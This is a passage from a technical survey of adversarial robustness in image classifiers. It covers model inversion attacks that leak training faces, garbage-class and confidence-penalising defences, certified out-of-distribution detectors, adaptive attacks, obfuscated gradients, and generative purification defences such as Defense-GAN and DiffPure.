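### When inverted images reveal the training data

Recognisable inversions are a problem if the training data is private. If a classifier identifies people by their faces, a realistic image inverted from the class "Alice" might reveal what Alice looks like, which a fooling image would not. Mejia and colleagues therefore argue that defending a classifier against perturbations makes model inversion attacks easier.

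The comparison covered two wide ResNets of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, plus an ordinary VGG16. The simplest attack started from a grey image and raised the logit of a chosen class. The ordinary ResNet labelled the image "bird" within 3 steps. The adversarially trained one took 1,136, and its finished picture looked much more like a bird. The step counts exaggerate the difference in how far the images moved from grey, because the attack multiplied the raw gradient by a step size, so a network with smaller gradients would need more steps to make the same change.

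To measure leakage, Mejia and colleagues matched each inverted image to the training image with the most similar features, then computed the L2 distance between the two images. The distance averaged 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary ResNet and 132.5 for VGG16. They matched images using each network's own features, which makes the distances harder to compare. The measure also can't show whether an inverted image copies a particular bird or depicts a typical one, and Mejia and colleagues say that this question needs more work.

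Newer attacks add a generator of realistic faces. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. If g is the classifier's gradient with respect to the image, and J is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each generator input, then a small gradient step on those inputs changes the image in the direction JJᵀg. This keeps only the part of g that corresponds to changes the generator can make and removes the rest, which looks like noise.

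They measured what share of the gradient's length lies in those directions and found that the gradients of ordinary classifiers score only slightly higher than random vectors. They then fine-tuned a face classifier to raise a similar score, using the directions of another image model. They judged the attacks by whether a separate classifier could identify the person in each reconstructed face.

| Network | Alignment score in training | Accuracy on real faces | Attack success |
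|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that better-aligned gradients make a network more vulnerable. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, since attack success rises by less than three points and then falls by eleven. They suggest that Model C leaks less because too much alignment has made it generalise less well.

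Improving the attack had a larger effect. Averaging the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image raised success against a ResNet-18 trained on faces from 81.51% to 93.76%. Averaging may remove some of the gradient's noise, and Fort and Whitaker's altered copies probably help their search for a similar reason. A defender therefore can't count on noisy gradients to stop an attack.

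### Do non-robust features protect privacy?

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) makes the strongest case for a trade-off between robustness and privacy. Many defences are designed to make a network store less information about its training images, but Torp and colleagues argue that these defences work for a different reason.

A face classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels memorised them with 99.6% accuracy, but the attack failed to reconstruct the faces. Against another network, trained on images with 97.8% of their pixels deleted, the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. So a network can memorise its training data without exposing it to this attack, and faces can be exposed even if the network saw only a small fraction of their pixels.

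They compared leakage with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four perturbation attacks. Across 18 undefended and defended networks, a regression on accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy explained about 93% to 95% of the variation in leakage, with ordinary accuracy adding little. This fits poorly with Peng and colleagues' explanation of Model C, which relies on a loss of general performance.

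At the usual budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, nearly all of these networks had zero accuracy. Torp and colleagues therefore used much smaller budgets, all below one level. At about an eighth of a level, an undefended ResNet-152 was 89.9% accurate, while one with the TL-DMI defence was 0% accurate. The privacy attack succeeded 88.2% of the time on the undefended network and 19.0% on the defended one. The regression therefore compares networks that are all fragile by normal standards, and doesn't directly show how much a strongly robust network would leak. It also doesn't hold for defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients.

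Their last experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. *Anti-adversarial training* perturbs a picture of one person until the network labels it as another, then rewards the network for giving it that wrong label:

L(f(x), y) + λ · min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y′)

Here y′ is the other person's label and λ sets the weight of the second term. This resembles training on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the network also learns the correct labels of the unaltered pictures. Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly chose five to receive the second term. Adding the term reduced attack success from 84% to 6.5%.

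This shows that pushing a network towards non-robust features can hide faces from these attacks. The result supports Mejia and colleagues' conclusion only indirectly, because the method makes networks less robust instead of more. It also lets anyone who can submit images to such a network change its labels with tiny perturbations. An owner has to decide whether leaked faces or wrong labels would do more harm.

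### The limits of the protection

Adversarial training gives partial protection against perturbation attacks. It has improved robustness on small datasets, but Fort and Whitaker wrote in 2025 that no solution had emerged at scale. It also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Mejia and colleagues' robust ResNet was 78.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary one. The robust ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues inverted was only 45% accurate, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 is more than 70% accurate. The protection is specific to the kind of change used in training, so Song and colleagues could still fool robust MNIST classifiers with newly generated digits.

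The training objective gives no reason to expect low confidence on inputs far from the data. The inner attack never moves more than ε from a training image, and the target is always a real class, so the network is never trained to give low confidence on noise images. Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs also applies to ReLU networks however they were trained.

The experiments with real networks are less clear. Teterwak and colleagues found signs that a robust classifier is less confident about blurry, low-contrast images. But in Mejia and colleagues' test, the robust network gave its inverted bird a logit of 44, compared with an average of 7 for training images. The ordinary network gave its own inverted bird 150, compared with an average of 11. The robust network evidently still scored an artificial image far above real ones, although a logit isn't a measure of confidence.

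That high score isn't necessarily an error, because a person might also call the picture a bird. Adversarial training seems to reduce fooling images mainly by making gradient searches end at recognisable pictures. Getting low confidence on static requires training the network on such inputs or giving it a way to reject them.

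## Defences that teach a classifier to refuse an input

An ordinary classifier has to pick one of its classes even when the input is random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues say the traditional remedy is to add an output, called a garbage class, for inputs that belong to none of the real classes. Choosing training examples for this class is the hard part, because nearly all possible images belong in it.

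### Filling the garbage class with fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images to fool a network, added them to the training set as a new class, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new images to fool the second network. Half of the added images came from the first generation of each evolutionary run and half from the last, so the class contained both random patterns and finished fooling images.

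On MNIST they repeated this until they had trained 15 networks. By then, 19,000 of the 79,000 training images were fooling images. Evolution still produced new ones that the fifteenth network labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but each time it rose above 97% again for the next network. The networks' accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

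The defence worked better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images in the new class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, because a smaller number hadn't helped. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on real photographs. They suspect the reason is that a network can tell patterned images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits.

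The researchers showed the retrained network 70 patterned pictures that people had bred by hand on a website, to find out what it had learned. It put 45 of them in the garbage class, although it had never trained on pictures like these. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of pattern-producing networks in general. That helps against this search, but people had bred the pictures to look like things, so the network was also refusing images with recognisable content.

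An attacker can also choose a different style. Nguyen and colleagues didn't attack the retrained network with gradient ascent or evolved static, and they retrained the ImageNet network only once. The 11.7% also comes from running evolution for a fixed number of generations. A low score after one search doesn't rule out better images, as Gupta and colleagues showed for evolved static by searching longer.

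Negative examples made from random noise are easier to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it never gave any digit a probability above 0.5 on Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on real digits didn't fall, but a single gradient sign step from a noise sample could still produce a fooling image. The training had corrected the network's answers on typical noise, but a gradient step moves the input in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

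Another defence combines several networks in the hope that they don't share the same mistakes. Evolved images still reached an average confidence of 90% on many classes against Nguyen and colleagues' ensemble of three networks. That average requires at least 70% from each network, so one very confident network can't account for the results. However, two of the three networks had nearly the same design, so the test is weak evidence about more varied ensembles. Ensembles also offer little protection against perturbations, even when the attacker targets only one member. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one of their twelve maxout networks, the full ensemble still mislabelled 87.9% of the altered digits.

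### Inverting the classifier during training

Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images only after they had finished training each network. TIE, the method that Suhail and colleagues proposed in 2025, does it during training. The name stands for training, inversion and exclusion, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Add a garbage class to the classifier and fill it with Gaussian noise.
2. Train the classifier for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the real images and the garbage, weighting the classes to correct for their different sizes.
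3. Train a generator to invert the current classifier, and use it to make images for every class.
4. Measure the classifier's uncertainty on each real training image, and set a threshold at the mean plus half a standard deviation.
5. Move every inverted image whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold into the garbage class, then return to step 2.

Training runs for 20 epochs, and each epoch adds about 1,000 garbage images per class. For MNIST this comes to roughly 200,000, over three times the number of real digits. The finished classifier refuses any input that it assigns to the garbage class or whose uncertainty exceeds the final threshold.

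The uncertainty formula looks complicated in the paper, but with N outputs (including the garbage class) it simplifies to

u = N/(N − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ²)

This is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class and 1 when it spreads its probability evenly.

Suhail and colleagues trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. When the garbage class contained inverted images as well as the original noise, the classifier assigned between 80.1% and 99.4% of the unfamiliar images to it, compared with 22.7% to 46.9% when it contained only the noise. Adding the inverted images also raised accuracy on the familiar dataset slightly in every case, for example from 84.7% to 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

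They then tested whether the second check catches the images that escape the garbage class, using a threshold that accepts 95% of real images instead of the algorithm's threshold. For the MNIST classifier, a score based on distances between features (the Mahalanobis distance, described below) wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of the escaped images from any other dataset. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, however, every score they tried accepted about two-thirds or more of the escaped CIFAR-100 images. Since 16.4% of CIFAR-100 images escape the garbage class, about 11% get past both checks.

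None of these tests used images optimised to fool the finished classifier. Suhail and Sethi had shown that a generator can make counterfeits that a classifier labels confidently. Training a new generator against a TIE classifier would have been a natural test, but the paper doesn't report one. The results therefore show that TIE can detect images from other datasets, but not whether it resists images made to fool it.

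The defence may miss confident counterfeits because step 5 moves only images about which the classifier is uncertain into the garbage class. Suppose the real training images of a ten-class dataset have a mean uncertainty of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so that the threshold is 0.06. An inverted image with 94% confidence has an uncertainty of about 0.13 and goes into the garbage class. One with 99.99% confidence has an uncertainty of about 0.0002 and stays out, even if it looks like static. With these numbers, the garbage class excludes any image above about 97% confidence, though a defence against counterfeits needs those images most.

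TIE may still collect many images that look like static, because its generator targets soft probabilities and so produces images with lower confidence than the counterfeits. Training on the uncertain images could also lower the classifier's confidence in similar images that were never in the garbage class. Suhail and colleagues report that the inverted images become more confident over time and come to look like real examples of their classes. If that were always true, it would be right to leave the confident ones out. But their evidence is a selection of displayed images, and nobody counted how many of the confident inversions people could recognise.

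Moving all confident inversions into the garbage class wouldn't work either. Some of them may be good pictures of a 3, in which case the classifier would learn to refuse real 3s. Separating the good pictures from the garbage requires a judgment of what the image shows that is independent of the classifier, so the classifier's own uncertainty can't be used.

### Penalising confidence around noise

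A classifier without a garbage class can also refuse an input by spreading its probability evenly across the classes, which signals low confidence to the surrounding system. Hein and colleagues train for this directly, using batches that are half real images and half smoothed noise. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for the real images and the logarithm of the network's confidence for the noise, so training lowers the network's confidence on noise while keeping it high on real images.

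As with Goodfellow's network, this mostly fails once someone searches near the noise. Hein and colleagues therefore also developed *adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET), which replaces the second loss with its worst value nearby:

max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of ln(confidence at u)

This method is adversarial training with noise instead of photographs and equal probability for every class instead of the correct label. During training, PGD approximates the maximum with 40 steps. Hein and colleagues tested with 200 steps within the same distance.

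| Average confidence on noise after the PGD search | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Training on noise | 10.2% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ACET | 16.2% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 1.3% |

(The lowest possible value is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.)

Both kinds of training had almost no effect on accuracy. ACET also lowered confidence in altered photographs, which its training hadn't included. For CIFAR-10 images that an attack had changed by up to 0.1 per pixel, average confidence fell from 100% to 63.3%. But a threshold on confidence separated these images from real ones hardly better than chance.

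ACET has two limits that matter for fooling images. First, the low confidence it teaches a network to give on noise doesn't carry over to unfamiliar photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% with both ordinary training and ACET. Second, the search at test time stayed within 0.3 of a noise image, as in training. Someone inverting a classifier can search farther than that and can start from a black image instead.

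Hein and colleagues also ran their scaling and clipping test on the ACET networks, which gives an idea of how they behave outside that distance. Before clipping, the search always found a scaling factor that gave high confidence, as expected from their theorem about ReLU networks, though the MNIST images needed a median factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵. After clipping, confidence stayed above 95% for none of the images on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN.

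### What the guarantees cover

A failed PGD search doesn't prove that a confident input doesn't exist, and three later methods from overlapping groups of researchers replace the search with a proof. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, attach two density models to an ordinary classifier. One estimates how likely an image is under the training data, p(x|in), and the other how likely it is under a large collection of miscellaneous images, p(x|out). With M classes and equal weight on the two models, the probability of class y becomes

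p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) + p(x|out)/M] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)]

where p(y|x, in) is the original classifier's answer. If the image looks much more like the training data, the formula returns that answer. If it looks much more like the miscellaneous collection, the formula returns nearly 1/M for every class. The order of the classes never changes, so the method, called CCU (*certified certain uncertainty*), doesn't alter the predicted label.

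Both density models are sums of bell-shaped Gaussian functions, and the proof requires those for the miscellaneous images to be wider. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, that each model is one Gaussian centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for the miscellaneous images and 1 for the other model, and that the original classifier is completely certain of one of ten classes. The combined confidence is 70% at zero, 38% at a distance of 2, 16% at 3 and just over 10% at 5. Because a narrow Gaussian fades faster than a wide one, confidence must approach 1/M far from the data, whatever the network outputs. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues had proved for ReLU networks.

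Meinke and Hein also derive a bound on confidence within a given distance of any chosen point. For random noise images, they can certify regions where confidence never exceeds 1.1 times the minimum, and they checked that these regions contain no training or test images. But Gaussian functions describe images crudely, so the bound is useful only for inputs that look quite unlike the data.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted guarantees for more realistic cases. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation. It takes the lowest and highest value each pixel can have within the budget, then computes the same bounds for the units in each successive layer and finally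 for the differences between logits. For example, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the permitted region, a ten-class network's confidence can't exceed 23%. GOOD trains the network to lower this upper bound for millions of miscellaneous images.

The bound is always valid but often too high, because interval propagation treats each unit as if it could reach its worst value independently of the others. For example, if two hidden units both equal x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range from −2ε to 2ε when x can vary by ε either way. These errors build up from layer to layer.

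Bitterwolf and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%. They compute the guaranteed AUC from the upper bound on confidence for each out-of-distribution image, so no attack within the budget can push the AUC below it.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Budget per pixel | AUC, unaltered | AUC, after attack | Guaranteed AUC |
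|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pictures of clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The guarantee is excellent for house numbers but weak for CIFAR-10, where the guaranteed AUC of 42.3% is worse than guessing. That is still higher than the AUC of *outlier exposure* on the same images, which fell from 92.4% to 11.0% under an actual attack. Outlier exposure trains for low confidence on miscellaneous photographs without considering changes to them. ACET kept an AUC of 74.5% under attack, higher than GOOD's, but it has no guarantee. A strong guarantee may not be possible for letters, since changes of 0.3 per pixel could turn some letters into digits.

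(The CIFAR-10 version requires the guarantee for only the easiest 80% of the miscellaneous training images. Some of the others show CIFAR-10 classes, and demanding low confidence on those made the network unsure about real images too.)

The networks in GOOD have to be fairly shallow to keep the bounds tight. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore separate detection from classification in a method they call ProoD. A small network with interval bounds estimates the probability d that an input is familiar, and a classifier of any design assigns a probability to each class. The final probability of a class is d times the classifier's probability plus (1 − d)/K, where K is the number of classes. If d can't exceed 5% near some image, a ten-class system's confidence there can't exceed 14.5%, even if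 an attack makes the classifier fully confident. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy.

ProoD's confidence also falls on inputs far from the training data, because the small network's last layer has only negative weights. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so large hidden values can only lower the network's estimate of how familiar the input is.

GOOD and ProoD certify a region around one out-of-distribution image at a time. Even with a budget of 0.3, such a region covers at most 0.6 of each pixel's range, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the space of MNIST-sized images. No proof can guarantee low confidence over the whole space, because the space also contains the real digits. CCU's theorem covers every input beyond a certain distance from the training data, but a search for a fooling image can stay closer than that. A defender can therefore prove that confidence is low on every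 image near a given piece of static, but this doesn't show that the classifier has no fooling images.

### Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

All the methods so far require special training. Many detectors instead use a classifier that has already been trained. They compute a score from its outputs or hidden values and refuse the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Suhail and colleagues compare several common scores. The simplest is the *maximum softmax* score, which is the classifier's confidence. ODIN first divides the logits by a constant and adds a small perturbation to the input, which tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar images better.

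The *energy* score is −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), and the detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. Unlike confidence, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. If one logit is 6 and nine are 0, confidence is 98% and the energy is about −6. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the confidence unchanged but raises the energy to about 4, so the detector can refuse an input when the evidence for every class is weak.

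The *Mahalanobis* score uses a hidden layer. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and measures how far the input's features are from the nearest class average:

min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

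These scores were designed for images that nobody has optimised, and inversion undermines them fairly predictably. Energy is never higher than minus the largest logit, so a search that raises a logit also lowers the energy. An energy detector would have scored the artificial bird that Mejia and colleagues made for an ordinary ResNet as much more familiar than a real photograph, because the bird's logit was far above those of the training images.

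Feature-based scores have a similar weakness. A Mahalanobis detector working on a late layer would give a photograph nearly the same score as one of the noise-like metamers Feather and colleagues made of it. Any score computed only from a layer that discards information has this weakness, because the score can't depend on the discarded information.

Meinke and Hein tested several detectors by starting from uniform noise, which should be the easiest input to refuse. For each of 200 noise images, they ran PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts inside the region that CCU certifies. An attack succeeded if the detector scored the result as more familiar than the median real image. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

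| Detector | AUC on uniform noise | AUC after the search | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 96.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Average of five networks | 96.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ODIN | 98.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| CCU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0% |

An AUC of zero means that the detector rated every optimised noise image as more familiar than every real photograph. The five averaged networks had even had some adversarial training. The comparison favours CCU, since Meinke and Hein chose test regions where its confidence is provably low, but the other detectors still failed. A detector's performance on ordinary noise is evidently a poor guide to its performance on noise optimised to fool it.

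### Attacks designed for the detector

Testing a detector properly requires an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that far from the data, every unit in a ReLU layer may output zero. The input gradient is then zero, so PGD cannot make progress, and a detector can look robust only because the search got stuck. They used several restarts and also tried images optimised against other networks. Without these steps, they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods, and they warn that their results under attack may still overstate robustness. Meinke and colleagues (2021) report that better adapted attacks broke two published defences.

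Newer detectors still have this problem. *TriScore* (2026) combines an energy score with probes of the nearby decision boundary and a check on whether the prediction stays the same under simple transformations of the image. Its adaptive test counts an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector, set to flag 5% of normal images, misses it. A weight λ controls how strongly the attack is optimised to avoid detection.

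| Successful attacks | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ignores the detector (λ = 0) | 77.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% | 16.3% |
| Best λ for the attacker | 96.0% | 97.2% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| Too much weight on the detector (λ = 4) | 24.2% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 21.6% |

Swin-T, a vision transformer, looks the safest of the four under the ordinary attack but is the easiest to beat under the adaptive one. The last row shows that a single badly chosen setting can be misleading, presumably because an attack that puts too much weight on making the input look familiar often fails to change the label.

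The images aimed at TriScore also got past detectors based on energy, maximum softmax and three other scores at least 99% of the time. The images weren't tuned for those detectors, so direct attacks would probably succeed at least as often. *TriScore* states that its detector isn't robust to this kind of attack.

Other researchers are trying to make the features themselves harder to manipulate. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a method that smooths the loss, and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also relies on smoothing.

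Researchers also disagree about how a detector should treat a slightly altered photograph. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* criticises earlier detectors for treating such images as out-of-distribution, since a picture of a dog with a little noise added is still a picture of a dog. Meinke and colleagues think that a change like camera noise should make no difference, but that a highly unusual perturbation could reasonably count as out-of-distribution.

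The answer matters in practice because a system that refuses an input may still have to act. A phone that refuses a suspicious face only has to ask for a passcode, but a car that refuses to classify an altered stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. ProoD's guarantees cover only images that were unfamiliar before any alteration, so a small change to a familiar image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, can still make it give the wrong label with high confidence.

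## Defences that compare an input with a generative model

A classifier's outputs don't reliably show whether an image is worth labelling, so some defences use a second network that has learned what real images look like, often a generator G. The set of images G can produce is called its *range*. If G's random input z has 100 entries, its range lies on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. If G is trained well, its range contains an image close to every real digit and little else. A defender can replace each input with the nearest image in the range, or reject the input if nothing in the range is near.

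These defences have to find the input z from which the generator best reproduces a given image. They therefore invert the generator, starting from one image, whereas inverting a classifier starts from a label that a vast number of images share. The generator usually can't reproduce the image exactly, and the remaining difference, the reconstruction error, indicates how far the image is from those the generator can produce.

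### Projecting the input before classifying it

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on unaltered images. For each input x, they then use gradient descent to approximate

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and give the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search normally takes 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and keeps the closest result. Several starts are necessary because many searches end in a bad place. With 100 steps and one start, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits was only 70.4%, compared with 99.7% with 20 starts. The slowest ten-start search they timed took about 0.68 seconds per image, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one forward pass.

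Projection can increase the change needed to flip a label, as in the three-input classifier with the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃. Suppose the generator produces only inputs whose first two numbers are equal, so projecting an input replaces those two numbers with their average. The real input (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) has a score of 0.1, which makes it class A. A sign step against class A gives (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0.3 − ε). Without the defence, this lowers the score by 5ε and flips the label once ε exceeds 0.02. Projection cancels the first two changes, so the score falls by only 2ε and the label flips once ε exceeds 0.05.

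But an attacker who knows about the projection can make an adversarial input that the projection doesn't alter. The score then falls further, by 3ε, and the label flips at a smaller ε, about 0.033. The defence still helps, but less than it appears to against the first attack.

Samangouei and colleagues reported that the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 cut one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, but only to 98.8% with Defense-GAN in front of the classifier. They also reported that, on pictures of clothing, accuracy under the same attack was 10.2% without the defence and 87.9% with it.

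These figures come from white-box attacks, and the black-box attacks in the same paper did more damage. Images made on two substitute networks lowered the defended classifier's accuracy to 93.1% and 91.4% on digits, and to 58.6% and 47.9% on clothing. A white-box attacker could have submitted those images, so the white-box tests can't have measured the defence's true strength. Samangouei and colleagues argue that the defence resists gradient attacks because the attacker has to differentiate through every step of the search for z. That makes the gradient hard to compute, but it doesn't mean adversarial images are rare.

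### Hidden gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a common failure in which a defence stops gradient attacks although adversarial images still exist. This can happen when the defence contains a step with no usable derivative, adds randomness, or runs a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

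They also list five warning signs:

- One gradient step works better than many.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient searches don't.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Defense-GAN's published results show the second of the five signs of hidden gradients. A defence that shows none of them may still hide gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, though it doesn't cover every case.

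One of the attacks that Athalye and colleagues developed is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Suppose a defence g cleans the image before the classifier f sees it. BPDA runs both as usual in the forward direction, but treats g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

This approximation is reasonable when g(x) is close to x. In the three-input example it gives the weaker of the two attacks on the projection, but the direction averaged over many steps is often good enough.

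PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 46%, but BPDA reduced this to 9%. BPDA was less effective against Defense-GAN on MNIST, leaving an accuracy of 55%.

### Adversarial images inside the range

Athalye and colleagues showed that a generator's range can contain adversarial images by finding images G(z) that were close to real digits but that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, so it would offer no protection. Defense-GAN's imperfect search returns a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy therefore came from errors in its search.

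In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2019, first circulated in 2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues study a version that can also reject inputs. It projects the image, rejects it if the reconstruction error is at least η, and otherwise classifies the projection. They call it ineffective and use it mainly to develop an attack. If a real image x and an altered copy x′ within ε of it both pass the check, their projections can be at most 2η + ε apart. The attack therefore searches for two codes, z and z′, whose images are within that distance of each other but get very different labels.

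Jalal and colleagues break Defense-GAN by searching for one code whose image is near a given test digit. They add random noise to the generated image and average the loss over many samples, so that the classifier still gives the wrong label when the defender's search is inexact. This cut accuracy to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the original settings. The generator can reproduce such an image exactly, so a defence that rejects poorly reconstructed images would accept it if its search were good.

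The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.0051 per pixel, but the printed formula divides the L2 distance by 784, so the budget allows an L2 distance of about 4. That is well above the 1.5 that Jalal and colleagues use when training their own robust classifier. The 3% figure assumes that the altered digits still look like the originals, which is less certain at that distance.

Their results on faces also show how much the projection step matters. They generated pairs of nearly identical faces, and a gender classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the valid pairs. But when the pairs went through the whole defence, none received different labels, because the projection didn't reproduce the faces exactly. Some pairs also differed in slight but meaningful ways, such as facial hair, so different labels were sometimes reasonable.

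The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that adversarial images made by generative models may defeat projection because they don't depend on an added perturbation. The digits Song and colleagues generated with a GAN are an example, at least if the defender's generator can produce similar digits.

### Choosing the class that reproduces the input best

A mislabelled image inside the range is a problem only because a conventional classifier still has the last word. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, remove that classifier. They train a generator G(z, c) that takes a class c as well as z, and for each class they search for the z that minimises

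‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z)

where P(z) is the probability of z under the distribution used in training. The predicted class is the one with the lowest result. The second term discourages unusual codes, which could otherwise let the generator for one digit imitate another. Without it, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%.

With 200 steps from each of ten starts for each of ten classes, one image takes 20,000 gradient steps. With the same number of steps and starts, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take two million per image.

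In principle, this design has some built-in robustness. Moving an image by an L2 distance d changes its distance from any fixed picture by at most d. If the search always finds the true minimum, each class's loss also changes by at most d, so the label can't change unless the two lowest losses were within 2d of each other. A conventional deep network has no such bound unless its designers impose one. But the experiments allow each MNIST pixel to change by 0.3, which can move an image by up to 8.4, so the bound guarantees little against attacks of that size.

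| Accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD | Adversarial training under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 84.5% | 41.8% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

Adversarial training did better on both datasets. Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that their method doesn't hide gradients, since the input appears directly in the loss. White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, as they should if gradients aren't hidden. On MNIST, however, PGD was barely stronger than a single-step attack, so a better attack may exist. They also compare their results with Defense-GAN's 55% under BPDA, but Athalye and colleagues obtained that figure with an L2 budget, so the results aren't directly comparable.

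### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Most recent purification defences use diffusion models. The best known is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It mixes the input with random noise,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

and then runs the model's denoising steps to get back to a clean image. The choice of a is a compromise, since more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

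Noise alone can't mask the perturbation. With a = 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. But random changes mostly cancel out, so for a linear score with equal-sized weights on the image's 3,072 values, the perturbation's effect would still be about 17 times the noise's typical effect. The denoising therefore has to counter much of the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent change.

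In the original tests, DiffPure's reported accuracy under attack exceeded that of adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. The attack had to differentiate through dozens of denoising steps, and storing all their intermediate values takes a lot of memory. The tests used the *adjoint method*, which needs little memory but gives only approximate gradients in practice.

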